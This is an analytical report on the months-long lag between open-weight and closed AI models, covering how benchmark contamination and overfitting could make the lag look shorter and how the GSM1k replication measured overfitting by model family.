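# How far open-weight AI models lag closed ones once benchmark contamination is corrected for

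## What the lag is and how overfitting could hide part of it

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through an app or programming interface that the developer controls. The best closed models are generally ahead of the best open-weight ones, and people usually express this lag in months. They estimate it from benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and different benchmarks can give very different estimates.

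One example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek published in April 2026. According to *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), by the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the scores DeepSeek reported put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two American closed models that were then about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, which include tasks it has never published, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own estimate, based on reasoning benchmarks and given in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), falls in between, with the model trailing the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

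Some open-weight models may score better on well-known benchmarks than their ability warrants. If so, and if the best closed models have no such advantage, the usually quoted lag of three to six months is too short.

Security defenders and governments both plan around the quoted lag. The UK's AI Security Institute treats it as preparation time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), because defenders who have the best closed systems today can act before similar hacking ability becomes available without safeguards, in weights that nobody can recall. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in a passage quoted by GovAI research scholar Zilan Qian in ChinaTalk that American companies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If the real lag is longer than the quoted one, defenders have more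 time than they think and governments have more room to slow development.

### Months and points

The closed frontier on a given date is the best score any closed model released by then has reached, and the open frontier is the same for open-weight models. The lag is the number of months since the closed frontier reached the open frontier's current score. The score gap is the difference in points between the two frontiers on the same date.

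An invented example gives both from the same data:

| Month of release | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January | Closed A | 50 |
| May | Closed B | 60 |
| November | Closed C | 70 |
| November | Open D | 60 |

In November the score gap between D and C is 10 points. The lag is six months, because B, the first closed model to reach 60, came out in May. If B had come out in September, the score gap would still be 10 points but the lag would be only two months. If no better open-weight model appears by the following January, the lag will have grown to eight months even though D has not changed.

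*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), applies the same rule to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several hard benchmarks. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, and by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. One could fairly describe the gap as three months or nine points, but the two descriptions would probably give readers different impressions.

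The lag is how long ago closed models first reached the scores that open-weight models have just matched. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, separates it from the question of when open-weight models will match today's best closed ones. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same score thresholds on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. The length of that gap is clear, but it could be dated to September, as the time the new closed lead would last, or to January, as the age of the lead R1 had just closed. The analysis dates it to January. Using September would leave out every lead that open-weight models have not yet closed, and so bias the most recent figures towards short lags.

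This is awkward for the defenders, who want to know when open-weight models will have the capabilities that closed models have this month. The best available evidence is how long earlier leads lasted. AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

An estimate of the lag also depends on whose frontiers it compares. CAISI tracks separate frontiers for American and Chinese models, and counts a model as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. This split does not quite match the one between open and closed models. In Epoch AI's table of models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has open weights, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is available only through an interface. Lately, though, the two comparisons have given nearly the same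 results. When the LessWrong analysis kept only the Chinese open-weight models, its results barely changed for any date after July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese models were notably further behind.

### How a score can be too high

A benchmark is contaminated for a particular model if its questions, or close copies of them, were in that model's training data. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train on text from the public web, where people copy, discuss and solve benchmark questions. A developer who does not filter carefully will take in some of the answers.

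Training to the test can happen without a single leaked question. A developer does it by choosing data, tasks or model versions because they raise a benchmark score. Choosing between versions is enough. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a model, all of which would get 70% of questions of a certain kind right, and tries them on a benchmark of 200 such questions. Luck alone spreads their scores by about three points either way. If the team releases the version with the top score, that score will be around 75 on average, five points above what the model can do. (Real versions of one model share many of their mistakes, so the gain is likely to be smaller.)

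A model has overfit a known benchmark, whatever the cause, if it scores higher on it than it would on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The difference is the score's inflation. A model that scores 90 on the benchmark and would score 80 on equivalent new questions has 10 points of inflation.

The score alone can't reveal any of this, because it only counts right answers. A model that works out 90 answers and a model that works out 80 and remembers 10 both get 90. Inspecting the training data would, at least in principle, help with contamination, but developers can release a model's weights without its training data. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and people who download the weights get none of that text. So outsiders have to infer overfitting from how scores change when the questions change, and even then the cause is uncertain. *How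 far behind are open models* finds open-weight models further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, and suggests that their developers are doing "some combination" of leaving test data unfiltered and training to the test, but it doesn't estimate how much of each.

Some training raises benchmark scores by improving the skill being tested, which is not overfitting. A model trained on thousands of competition mathematics problems may really get better at competition mathematics, and its score would then hold up on new questions of the same kind. But the skill may not carry over to the work people want done. The LessWrong analysis suggests that this problem, too, may affect open-weight models more, because large closed developers have more varied data, more business customers and less need for high benchmark scores. If so, the lag on real work is longer than even private benchmarks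 would show. The analysis labels this idea speculation, and this report treats it as such.

### Public, private and fresh tests

Anyone can read the questions of a public benchmark. A typical example is GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists answer correctly and most non-specialists do not. Publishing the questions lets others check the results, but it also means that any developer can pick them up when collecting data.

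The owner of a private benchmark does not publish its questions. CAISI's PortBench, for example, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language and scores the result on hidden test cases. Developers do not have the tasks, so contamination is unlikely and they cannot train on the tasks directly, though they can still train on similar ones. Artificial Analysis has also rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that developers cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* (2026).

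A semi-private benchmark is one whose questions some outside parties may have seen. The usual example is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Some exposure is hard to avoid when testing closed models, because the tester normally has to send the questions to a service run by the developer or a cloud company. A tester can run an open-weight model on their own machines, as CAISI does, without sharing the questions. Repeated testing may therefore expose a private benchmark to closed developers more than to open ones, though people usually worry about the opposite. CAISI describes the ARC-AGI-2 set as uncontaminated, while the LessWrong analysis groups it with the private benchmarks but flags the exposure.

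A low score on a private benchmark does not prove that a model overfitted to other benchmarks. PortBench and GPQA test different skills, and a model can be good at science questions and mediocre at rewriting programs. A fresh-set replication is a cleaner test. Researchers write new questions that match an existing benchmark in style and difficulty, then give both sets to the same models. If the match is good, a model that scores lower on the new questions was overfitted to the old ones. A good match is hard to achieve, and if the new questions are even slightly harder, every model will look overfitted. The drop matters for the lag only if it is larger for some models than for others.

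### Item response theory

Most estimates of the lag pool several benchmarks, and no two benchmarks are equally hard. CAISI deals with this through item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the record of who solved what. In the simplest version, the one CAISI uses, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

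p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. This is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is 50%; when ability is one unit higher it is 73%, and two units higher, 88%. CAISI reports ability on a stretched scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model with an even chance at some task would thus have about a 91% chance if it were 400 points stronger. Because difficulty belongs to the task and ability to the model, the method can place models on one scale even when some results are missing. CAISI filled in V4 Pro's score on a set of 285 hacking challenges in this way, from a subset of them.

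Item response theory does not correct for overfitting. Its formula has no term for whether a model has already seen a question, so a memorized answer raises the model's estimated ability as much as a worked-out one, even on a hard question the model would otherwise have failed. But if nearly all the models have seen the question, most of them answer it correctly, the method rates it as easy, and no model gains much over the others.

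### When overfitting shortens the lag

The lag is understated only if the scores of open-weight models are inflated more than those of the closed models they are compared with. This difference is the differential inflation, and converting it into months also depends on how fast the closed frontier was rising. The invented models from before can show when the lag is understated. Their published scores stay fixed at 60 for D and 50, 60 and 70 for A, B and C, and only the amount of inflation varies.

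| Inflation in the published scores | Real score of Open D | Real scores of Closed A, B, C | Real lag | Real score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50, 60, 70 | 6 months | 10 points |
| 10 points, open model only | 50 | 50, 60, 70 | 10 months | 20 points |
| 10 points, all models | 50 | 40, 50, 60 | 6 months | 10 points |
| 10 points, closed models only | 60 | 40, 50, 60 | none | none |

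If overfitting inflates every model's score by 10 points, the published lag is still correct. If it inflates only the closed models' scores by that much, the open model D has already caught up and the published lag is too long.

The last row matters in practice. *How far behind are open models* lists reasons to suspect that closed models' scores were inflated on two of the private benchmarks in its data. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC's puzzles had passed through closed developers' interfaces. Either could have raised closed scores and lengthened the apparent lag. Interpreting a low open score on a private test, or a suspiciously high one on a public test, therefore also requires knowing how closed models did on the same pair of tests.

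The closed models to check for inflated scores are the ones that the open-weight model has just caught up with. The lag depends on the closed models that score close to the open one, and those are usually some months old. In the example, suppose that only C, the newest, has a score inflated by 10 points. Its real score is then 60 and the score gap vanishes, but the lag is still six months, because B had reached 60 in May without inflation. We therefore learn little about the lag from evidence that this month's best closed model is clean.

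## Measuring the lag before any correction

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 that don't correct for overfitting put the lag between three and six months. Part of that spread comes from differences in how people measure capability, which models they count, when they consider an open-weight model to have caught up with a closed one, and whether they measure the lag only on the days models come out or on every day.

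### The measure of capability

The most quoted estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it by fitting a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks, which gives each AI model a single score. In Epoch's May 2026 table, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scored about 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Models with too few public results get no score.

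The choice of index can change the lag by many months. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, was released in December 2024. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as yaroslavvb reads it, V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, which put it 9.8 months behind, the longest lag in that record. In the version of ECI that Epoch AI published in October 2025, V3 scored 132.3, well above Claude 3 Opus at 126.8. No closed model had passed 132.3 until OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024, so V3 was about three and a half months behind on this index.

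The measured lag depends heavily on which benchmarks are averaged. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, the company Doubleword calculated the lag separately on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis tracks. On coding, open-weight models went from 15 months behind to only one or two. On most of the other tests the lag grew moderately, and the average over all 18 stayed flat at just under five months. An index that gives coding a lot of weight will therefore show open models catching up quickly, which makes the forecast in the title look fragile.

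The ranking of newer models also depends on the benchmark. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports a comparison of leaderboards that the analyst firm RedMonk made in September 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, was third on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software, but tenth on Vals Index v2, which is closer to practical work.

The value of a point can also change when the makers of an index revise it. In October 2025 Epoch described the average score gap of 7 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o3, which then scored 150.0 and about 144.2. By May 2026 o3 had risen to 147.3 while GPT-5 was still at 150, so the gap between them had fallen by about half. The October gap of 7 points and the May gap of 8 are therefore not quite comparable.

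The scale of the Artificial Analysis index also seems to have changed. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), dated 30 April, the best open-weight models scored 54, six points behind GPT-5.5. By June the new open leader, GLM-5.2, scored only 51. A new leader can't have a lower score than the old one on an unchanged scale. A lag measured in months is less affected by such revisions, as long as all the models are rescored on the new version, because it depends mainly on how the models rank.

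### Which models count

An open-weight model joins the open frontier when people can download it, which may be later than when they can first use it. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* dates the launch of Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, with the weights to follow later that month. If Moonshot kept to its plan, the two dates are a couple of weeks apart at most, but the gap can be much longer. According to RedMonk, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 96 days after announcing it, and such delays have been getting longer across the industry, increasingly for commercial reasons. The date of the weights is the right one to use if the worry is that someone will strip a model's safeguards, while the launch date is right for a customer who only wants a cheap service.

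Whether a model counts as open can also depend on its licence. Epoch labels open weights as unrestricted, restricted or non-commercial. Alibaba has released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence, but the licence for its 2.4-trillion-parameter version limits commercial use. Those limits matter to companies but not to criminal hackers, who will ignore them. Some advocates use a stricter definition of "open source" that also requires developers to describe their training data. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that none of the 16 notable open releases in a survey by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, meets that standard, so under this definition there are almost no open models whose lag could be measured.

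Another way to measure the lag is to count only the open models that people can run on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises its August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. This lag is longer than the one for all open models. Kimi K3 is too large to run at home, so its release did not change this measure.

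Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models includes only models with enough public results. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for "safety, commercial, or competitive reasons", so it expects its estimate to understate the true gap.

This omission affects the score gap and the lag differently. In the earlier invented example, Open D scored 60 in November and Closed B had reached 60 in May. If a closed developer also had an unreleased model in November that would score 80, counting it would raise the score gap from 10 points to 20, but the lag would still be six months because B would still be the first closed model to have reached 60. If instead B was finished in February and its developer waited until May to release it, counting from February would increase the lag to nine months, but the score gap in November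 would not change.

The measured lag leaves out the time between a closed developer having a capability and releasing it. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch's table lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and, for the version Epoch scored, a release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. If the model OpenAI announced in December was as good as the one it released in April, every open-weight model whose lag Epoch counts from o3 was almost four months further behind OpenAI than the measured lag indicates. Those months matter to a government that wants to know how far ahead its companies are, but not to someone asking how much longer people will have to pay for a capability they can already buy.

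Missing scores for open-weight models have the opposite effect and make the gap look larger. When Epoch published its estimate in October 2025, the best open-weight model with a score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, at 139.6, about 10 points behind GPT-5. Epoch noted that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because it did not yet have enough results for newer open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It was right about the gap, but gpt-oss-120b later scored slightly below R1. A reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, released in July 2025 but still without a score in October, narrowed the gap instead. In Epoch's May 2026 table it scored 145.8, about 4 points behind GPT-5. That table also had no ECI score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This probably matters less, since Artificial Analysis had placed V4 Pro two points below Kimi K2.6, which Epoch did include.

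### When an open model has caught up

Under the literal definition of the lag, an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one when it scores at least as high. But index scores are estimates, and their uncertainty is large compared with the differences between neighbouring models.

Under the plain rule, a difference in score far too small to mean anything can change the measured lag by more than three months. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 on ECI, just below GPT-5's 150.00. Epoch's table doesn't list how GLM-5.1 can be accessed, so this example assumes it counts as open. Because GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5, its lag is counted from 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 became the closed leader, and comes to eight months. With a tenth of a point more, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been counted from 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro took the lead,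 and come to 4.6 months. Epoch's interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, which is far wider than that tenth of a point.

To deal with this, Epoch uses a method called the bootstrap to estimate how often the open model would come out ahead if the evidence had been slightly different. It draws benchmark scores at random from its collection, allowing repeats, until it has a new collection of the same size. It then refits the index to the new collection, which gives each model a slightly different score, and repeats the whole procedure many times. If an open-weight model beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up.

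The samples are "paired" because Epoch compares the two models within the same round. Looking only at whether their intervals overlap would be a mistake, because some rounds probably move all the strongest models up or down together. This widens each model's interval but gives little information about which of two models is better. The intervals of Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 Pro (155.8 to 167.5) overlap, although their estimates are almost 8 points apart.

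The 5% rule is generous to open-weight models because one that loses in 94% of the rounds still counts as having caught up. The plain rule would require it to be ahead on the best estimate. A sceptic could reasonably ask for a win in 95% of the rounds, which would give a longer lag than either rule. But the plain rule can be unfair to open-weight models. If an open model were exactly as good as a closed one, noise would put its score lower about half the time.

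The 5% rule can also favor open-weight models for which Epoch has few results, because their scores move more from round to round and so beat stronger models by luck more often. In the May table, gpt-oss-120b has a lower score than R1 (140.8 against 142.2), but the upper ends of their intervals are almost the same (148.0 and 148.2). A poorly tested model can therefore count as "not significantly worse" than a closed model even if a well-tested model of the same ability would be clearly worse. Open models tend to get fewer careful evaluations at first (several in the October table had none that Epoch could use), so this may shorten the measured lag somewhat. Epoch doesn't estimate by how much.

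### Lag on release day and lag today

The lag grows until a better open-weight model appears, so it is shortest on the day a new open leader comes out. The dates and scores in Epoch's May 2026 table show this. The lags below follow the plain rule, so they are longer than Epoch's own.

| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Score gap | When the closed frontier passed the open score | Lag |
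|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 points | 7 August 2025, with GPT-5 | 5.7 months |
| 6 April | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 9.5 points | 7 August 2025, with GPT-5 | 8.0 months |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 points | 18 November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| 28 May | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 7.8 points | 18 November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro | 6.3 months |

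Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind on the day Moonshot released it and 8.4 months behind on 19 April, the day before K2.6 replaced it, averaging 7.0 months over those twelve weeks. More generally, if a new open leader arrives every G months, each L months behind on arrival, the average lag over all days is L + G/2. The average lag would equal the lag on arrival only if open developers released improvements continuously.

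The record kept by yaroslavvb gives the release-day lag of each open-weight model that beat all earlier open ones, 23 out of 324 models. Recent lags are between about 2 and 3.5 months. The smallest is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. Release-day lags are useful for judging how fast open developers reproduce a given result, but the lag on a random day is longer by half the usual wait between releases.

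News coverage tends to come out when a model does, so the lags people read about are probably mostly release-day lags. An average over all days is more useful to defenders and governments who plan around the figure, and the current lag is more useful still if they can get it.

### Epoch's estimates of May 2026 and October 2025

Epoch AI's estimate of 29 May 2026 averages the lag on each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the last date on which the model then in the lead was not significantly better than it, by the 5% rule. The lag was the time since that date, and it averaged four months. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated ECI to be higher than the closed model's, with no allowance for uncertainty, the average rose to six months.

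The average score gap over the same days was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Calculating it doesn't require a rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one.

The four-month lag is shorter than the 8-point gap would suggest. Epoch compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the closed frontier rose by a little over one point a month. At that rate it gains between four and five points in four months, only about half of the score gap. Most of the rest comes from the 5% rule's allowance for uncertainty, so the four-month figure already favors open-weight models before any correction for overfitting. The six-month figure is closer to the lag as defined here, although a chance difference of a fraction of a point can change it considerably.

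Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published on 30 October 2025, covers January 2023 to October 2025. The headline lag is three months, and the more exact figure in the method note is 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). Epoch calls the 2026 gap "slightly larger" than in this earlier estimate.

The two estimates use different methods, however. In October, Epoch measured how much later the best open-weight model reached each ECI level than the best model overall, and gave equal weight to every level both had reached. The lag at a given level is fixed once an open model reaches it, and a closed lead that no open model has matched isn't counted. The May estimate gave equal weight to each day instead. This daily method includes the growth of the lag between open releases, so it would tend to give a higher number from the same data.

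Both methods count an open model as caught up even if it scores slightly below the closed one. In October, Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, though its ECI was 125 and GPT-4's was 126.

The lag also varied a great deal within the period of the October estimate. According to Epoch, Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, was on par with the closed leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. In the October table, that release raised the best closed score from 130.0 to 136.8, while Llama scored 128.1, so the gap grew from about 2 points to almost 9 in a day. An average over almost three years covers periods with practically no lag and others with a lag much longer than three months.

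The rise from 3.5 months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, because the methods differed, the index was revised and the earlier figure has a wide interval. It is also hard to use as evidence that the lag stayed the same.

By the end of October 2026, Epoch had published no newer estimate of the general lag. In September it found open-weight models about seven months behind on its furniture assembly test, in which models reason about 60 photos from three IKEA builds. In October it found them six to seven months behind on its index of hacking skills. Both lags are longer than four months, but they cover narrow skills, so neither replaces the general estimate.

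### Other estimates from public results

Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which is close to Epoch's figure. The 15 September 2026 version of its report on open-source AI uses data up to 1 September, three months later than Epoch's. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla fitted trends to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task an AI model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need.

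A fit like this converts a ratio of task lengths into time. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every T months and open models improve at the same rate, a closed model that can handle tasks R times as long is T × log₂(R) months ahead. With a doubling time of four months, for example, a ratio of 2.1 would mean a lead of about 4.3 months. If the two groups improve at different rates, the lead changes over time.

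The same report also gives the gap as a score, which makes it sound smaller. The best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. When Mozilla announced the first edition in July, it wrote that the performance gap had narrowed "to just 3%". According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024, almost nothing in February 2025, and 3.3 in mid-2026. Mozilla's own figures therefore show that the gap had widened again since early 2025, and "3%" alone doesn't convey a lag of more than four months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and TIME reported that its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the report as partly advocacy. The 4.4-month estimate doesn't look like advocacy, though, since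 it is slightly longer than Epoch's.

RedMonk asked when models became good enough for practical work, rather than comparing them on an index. It suggests that closed models reached that point in November 2025, with new versions of Claude Opus and ChatGPT, and that open-weight models did so by April 2026, or July at the latest. That would be a lag of five to eight months. RedMonk acknowledges that this threshold is a matter of judgment, but buyers may care about it more than about a composite score.

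The estimates of the general lag compare as follows. "Daily" means an average over all days in the period.

| Estimate | Measure | Way of counting | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, October 2025 | ECI | By capability level, allowing for uncertainty | 3.5 months (headline 3) |
| Epoch, May 2026 | ECI | Daily, 5% rule | 4 months |
| Epoch, May 2026 | ECI | Daily, open model must score higher | 6 months |
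| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | On release day, recent models | About 2 to 3.5 months |
| Doubleword, June 2026 | 18 separate benchmarks | Monthly, averaged over benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR task lengths | Fitted trends | 4.4 months |
| RedMonk, September 2026 | "Good enough" for practical work | Judgment | 5 to 8 months |

The release-day figures are the shortest, and the longer ones mostly come from stricter rules or from averaging over separate skills. This is roughly what one would expect if they all reflected the same lag of perhaps four to six months.

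That agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate. If scores on public tests are inflated more for open models than for closed ones, every lag estimate that uses those tests will be too short, and averaging more such estimates won't fix it. The bootstrap won't fix it either, because it resamples the existing scores. It can show how much the result depends on a few of them, but an inflated score stays inflated in every resample.

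Besides unreleased models, Epoch AI gives another reason why its four-month estimate may be too low. It points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, "plausibly because they more aggressively hillclimb on public benchmarks", meaning that developers keep adjusting a model in whatever direction raises its score. Epoch does not correct for this. The effect could be considerable, since *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones.

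## Checking which model families are overfitted, using newly written questions

Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more heavily than closed developers do. Fresh-set replications can test this by comparing a model's scores on old and new questions of the same kind.

The best-known replication of a language-model benchmark is GSM1k, which the data-labelling company Scale AI commissioned in 2024. It imitates GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A typical GSM8k problem asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends two friends a three-page letter twice a week. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how GSM1k was built and used to test 63 models. Developers have since replaced all of those models, but the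 study still shows how to find out which model families are overfitted.

### How Scale AI wrote and matched the questions

Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. The problem had to be solvable using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and its answer had to be a positive whole number. The researchers also told annotators how many steps the solution should take, so that the new set would have the same mix of short and long problems as GSM8k. They had roughly estimated GSM8k's mix by counting the calculations marked in its solutions, which didn't all use the same format.

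Reviewers then checked each problem, and a second group of annotators solved it without seeing the intended solution. If the two answers differed, the researchers discarded the problem. This cut 2,108 problems to 1,419, and a final audit cut them to 1,375. The remaining problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8k's. Language models make more mistakes with larger numbers, so the researchers discarded problems until the answers in the two sets were of similar size, which left 1,205. Scale AI paid its annotators about $180,000.

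To check the match, the researchers asked 19 people who had written none of the problems to pick out the one GSM1k question in sets of five, where the other four came from GSM8k, and paid them for correct picks. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, against 20% for guessing. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could well be luck. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new set is no harder and perhaps slightly easier. With so few people, though, this test could not have detected a modest mismatch in either direction.

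The researchers also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, and found almost no difference between their scores on the two sets. This check is weaker than it sounds because the largest GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its score had almost no room to drop.

### Separating overfitting from difficulty

A drop from the old set to the new one has two possible sources:

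drop = inflation + mismatch

Mismatch is the number of points a model would lose because the new questions are harder, and it is negative if they are easier. If it is the same for an open and a closed model, subtracting one model's drop in score from the other's cancels it and leaves the differential inflation. An imperfect match between the old and new questions therefore distorts an estimate of the lag less than an estimate of any one model's overfitting.

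The cancellation works well only for models with similar scores. Under item response theory, raising the difficulty by 0.1 on the ability scale lowers the score of a model that solves half the questions by about 2.5 points, and the score of a model that solves 95% of them by only about half a point. So if the new questions were a little harder, comparing a weak open model with a strong closed one would make the open model look overfitted.

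Scores also vary by chance. With about 1,200 questions in each set, the standard error of a drop is about two points for a model that solves half of them, and about one point at 90%. A three-point drop in a single mid-range model is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. Similar drops across several of one developer's models are stronger evidence, although their chance errors are partly correlated because all the models answered the same questions.

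### The drop for each family

All 63 models got the same standard prompt, which contained five worked examples from GSM8k's training questions. A program compared the last number in each reply with the correct answer. Because some models might do badly only with that prompt, the researchers repeated the test using a prompt with examples from outside GSM8k. The table gives the average drop for each family's models, in percentage points. A negative figure means the models did better on the new questions.

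| Family | Weights in mid-2024 | Models | Average drop, standard prompt | Smallest to largest | Average drop, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi chat models (01.AI) | Open | 2 | 5.8 | 3.5 to 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Xwin-Math (based on Llama 2) | Open | 3 | 5.3 | 3.4 to 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | Open | 6 | 3.8 | 1.1 to 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Open | 4 | 3.5 | 1.1 to 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Mistral, open models | Open | 7 | 2.5 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 0.9 |
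| Gemma (Google) | Open | 4 | 2.0 | −0.1 to 4.3 | 1.9 |
| CodeLlama (Meta) | Open | 11 | 1.9 | −0.7 to 4.5 | 2.0 |
| DBRX (Databricks) | Open | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Open | 3 | 0.7 | −1.1 to 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Command (Cohere) | Closed | 1 | 6.5 | | 5.1 |
| Mistral, closed models | Closed | 3 | 1.9 | −0.1 to 3.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | Closed | 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 to 0.9 | −1.2 |
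| Gemini (Google) | Closed | 4 | −0.7 | −3.8 to 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Closed | 4 | −0.8 | −2.2 to 0.9 | −0.8 |

Zhang and colleagues single out Phi and Mistral because nearly every version, whatever its size, did worse on the new questions. All six Phi models and all seven open Mistral models scored lower with the standard prompt, as did five of the Phi models and six of the Mistral models with the other prompt. No single Mistral drop is large enough to distinguish from noise, so the evidence that Mistral is overfitted is the consistency of the drops. Zhang and colleagues report the same tendency, to a lesser extent, in Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama.

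Llama 2 and DBRX show little sign of overfitting, so some open families did about as well on this test as the closed ones. Llama 3 is harder to judge. Its two 8-billion-parameter versions dropped by 5.4 and 6.2 points with the standard prompt but only 1.3 and 2.3 with the other. One possible reason is that the standard prompt's worked examples, which come from GSM8k, helped the models recall similar problems, but the study doesn't test this. Phi-3-medium's long-context version went from a drop of 4.4 points to a gain of 0.5 when the prompt changed. Correcting a single model's score with one of these figures could therefore give results that differ by about five points depending on the prompt.

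The GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on the new questions as on the old. The only large drop among these 12 models was 3.5 points, for an April 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with the second prompt. Overfitting probably doesn't explain that drop, because the version Google released a month later scored 1.4 points higher on the new questions than on the old with the same prompt.

### Why the first version reported 13 points

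People still often quote a maximum drop of 13 points, which comes from the first version of the paper, posted by Zhang and colleagues on 1 May 2024. The version they published at NeurIPS that year, posted on 22 November, gives a maximum of 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Scale AI's web page about the study still gives the older figure.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the fall, but a change in their set-up is a likely reason. For the first version, they used the evaluation software's default settings, which cut off each reply after 256 tokens. They later noticed that some models had not finished their working by then, and raised the limit to 1,000. A model cut off before reaching its answer was marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound. If this happened more often on the new questions, for which a model could not recite a familiar short solution, it would have exaggerated the drop.

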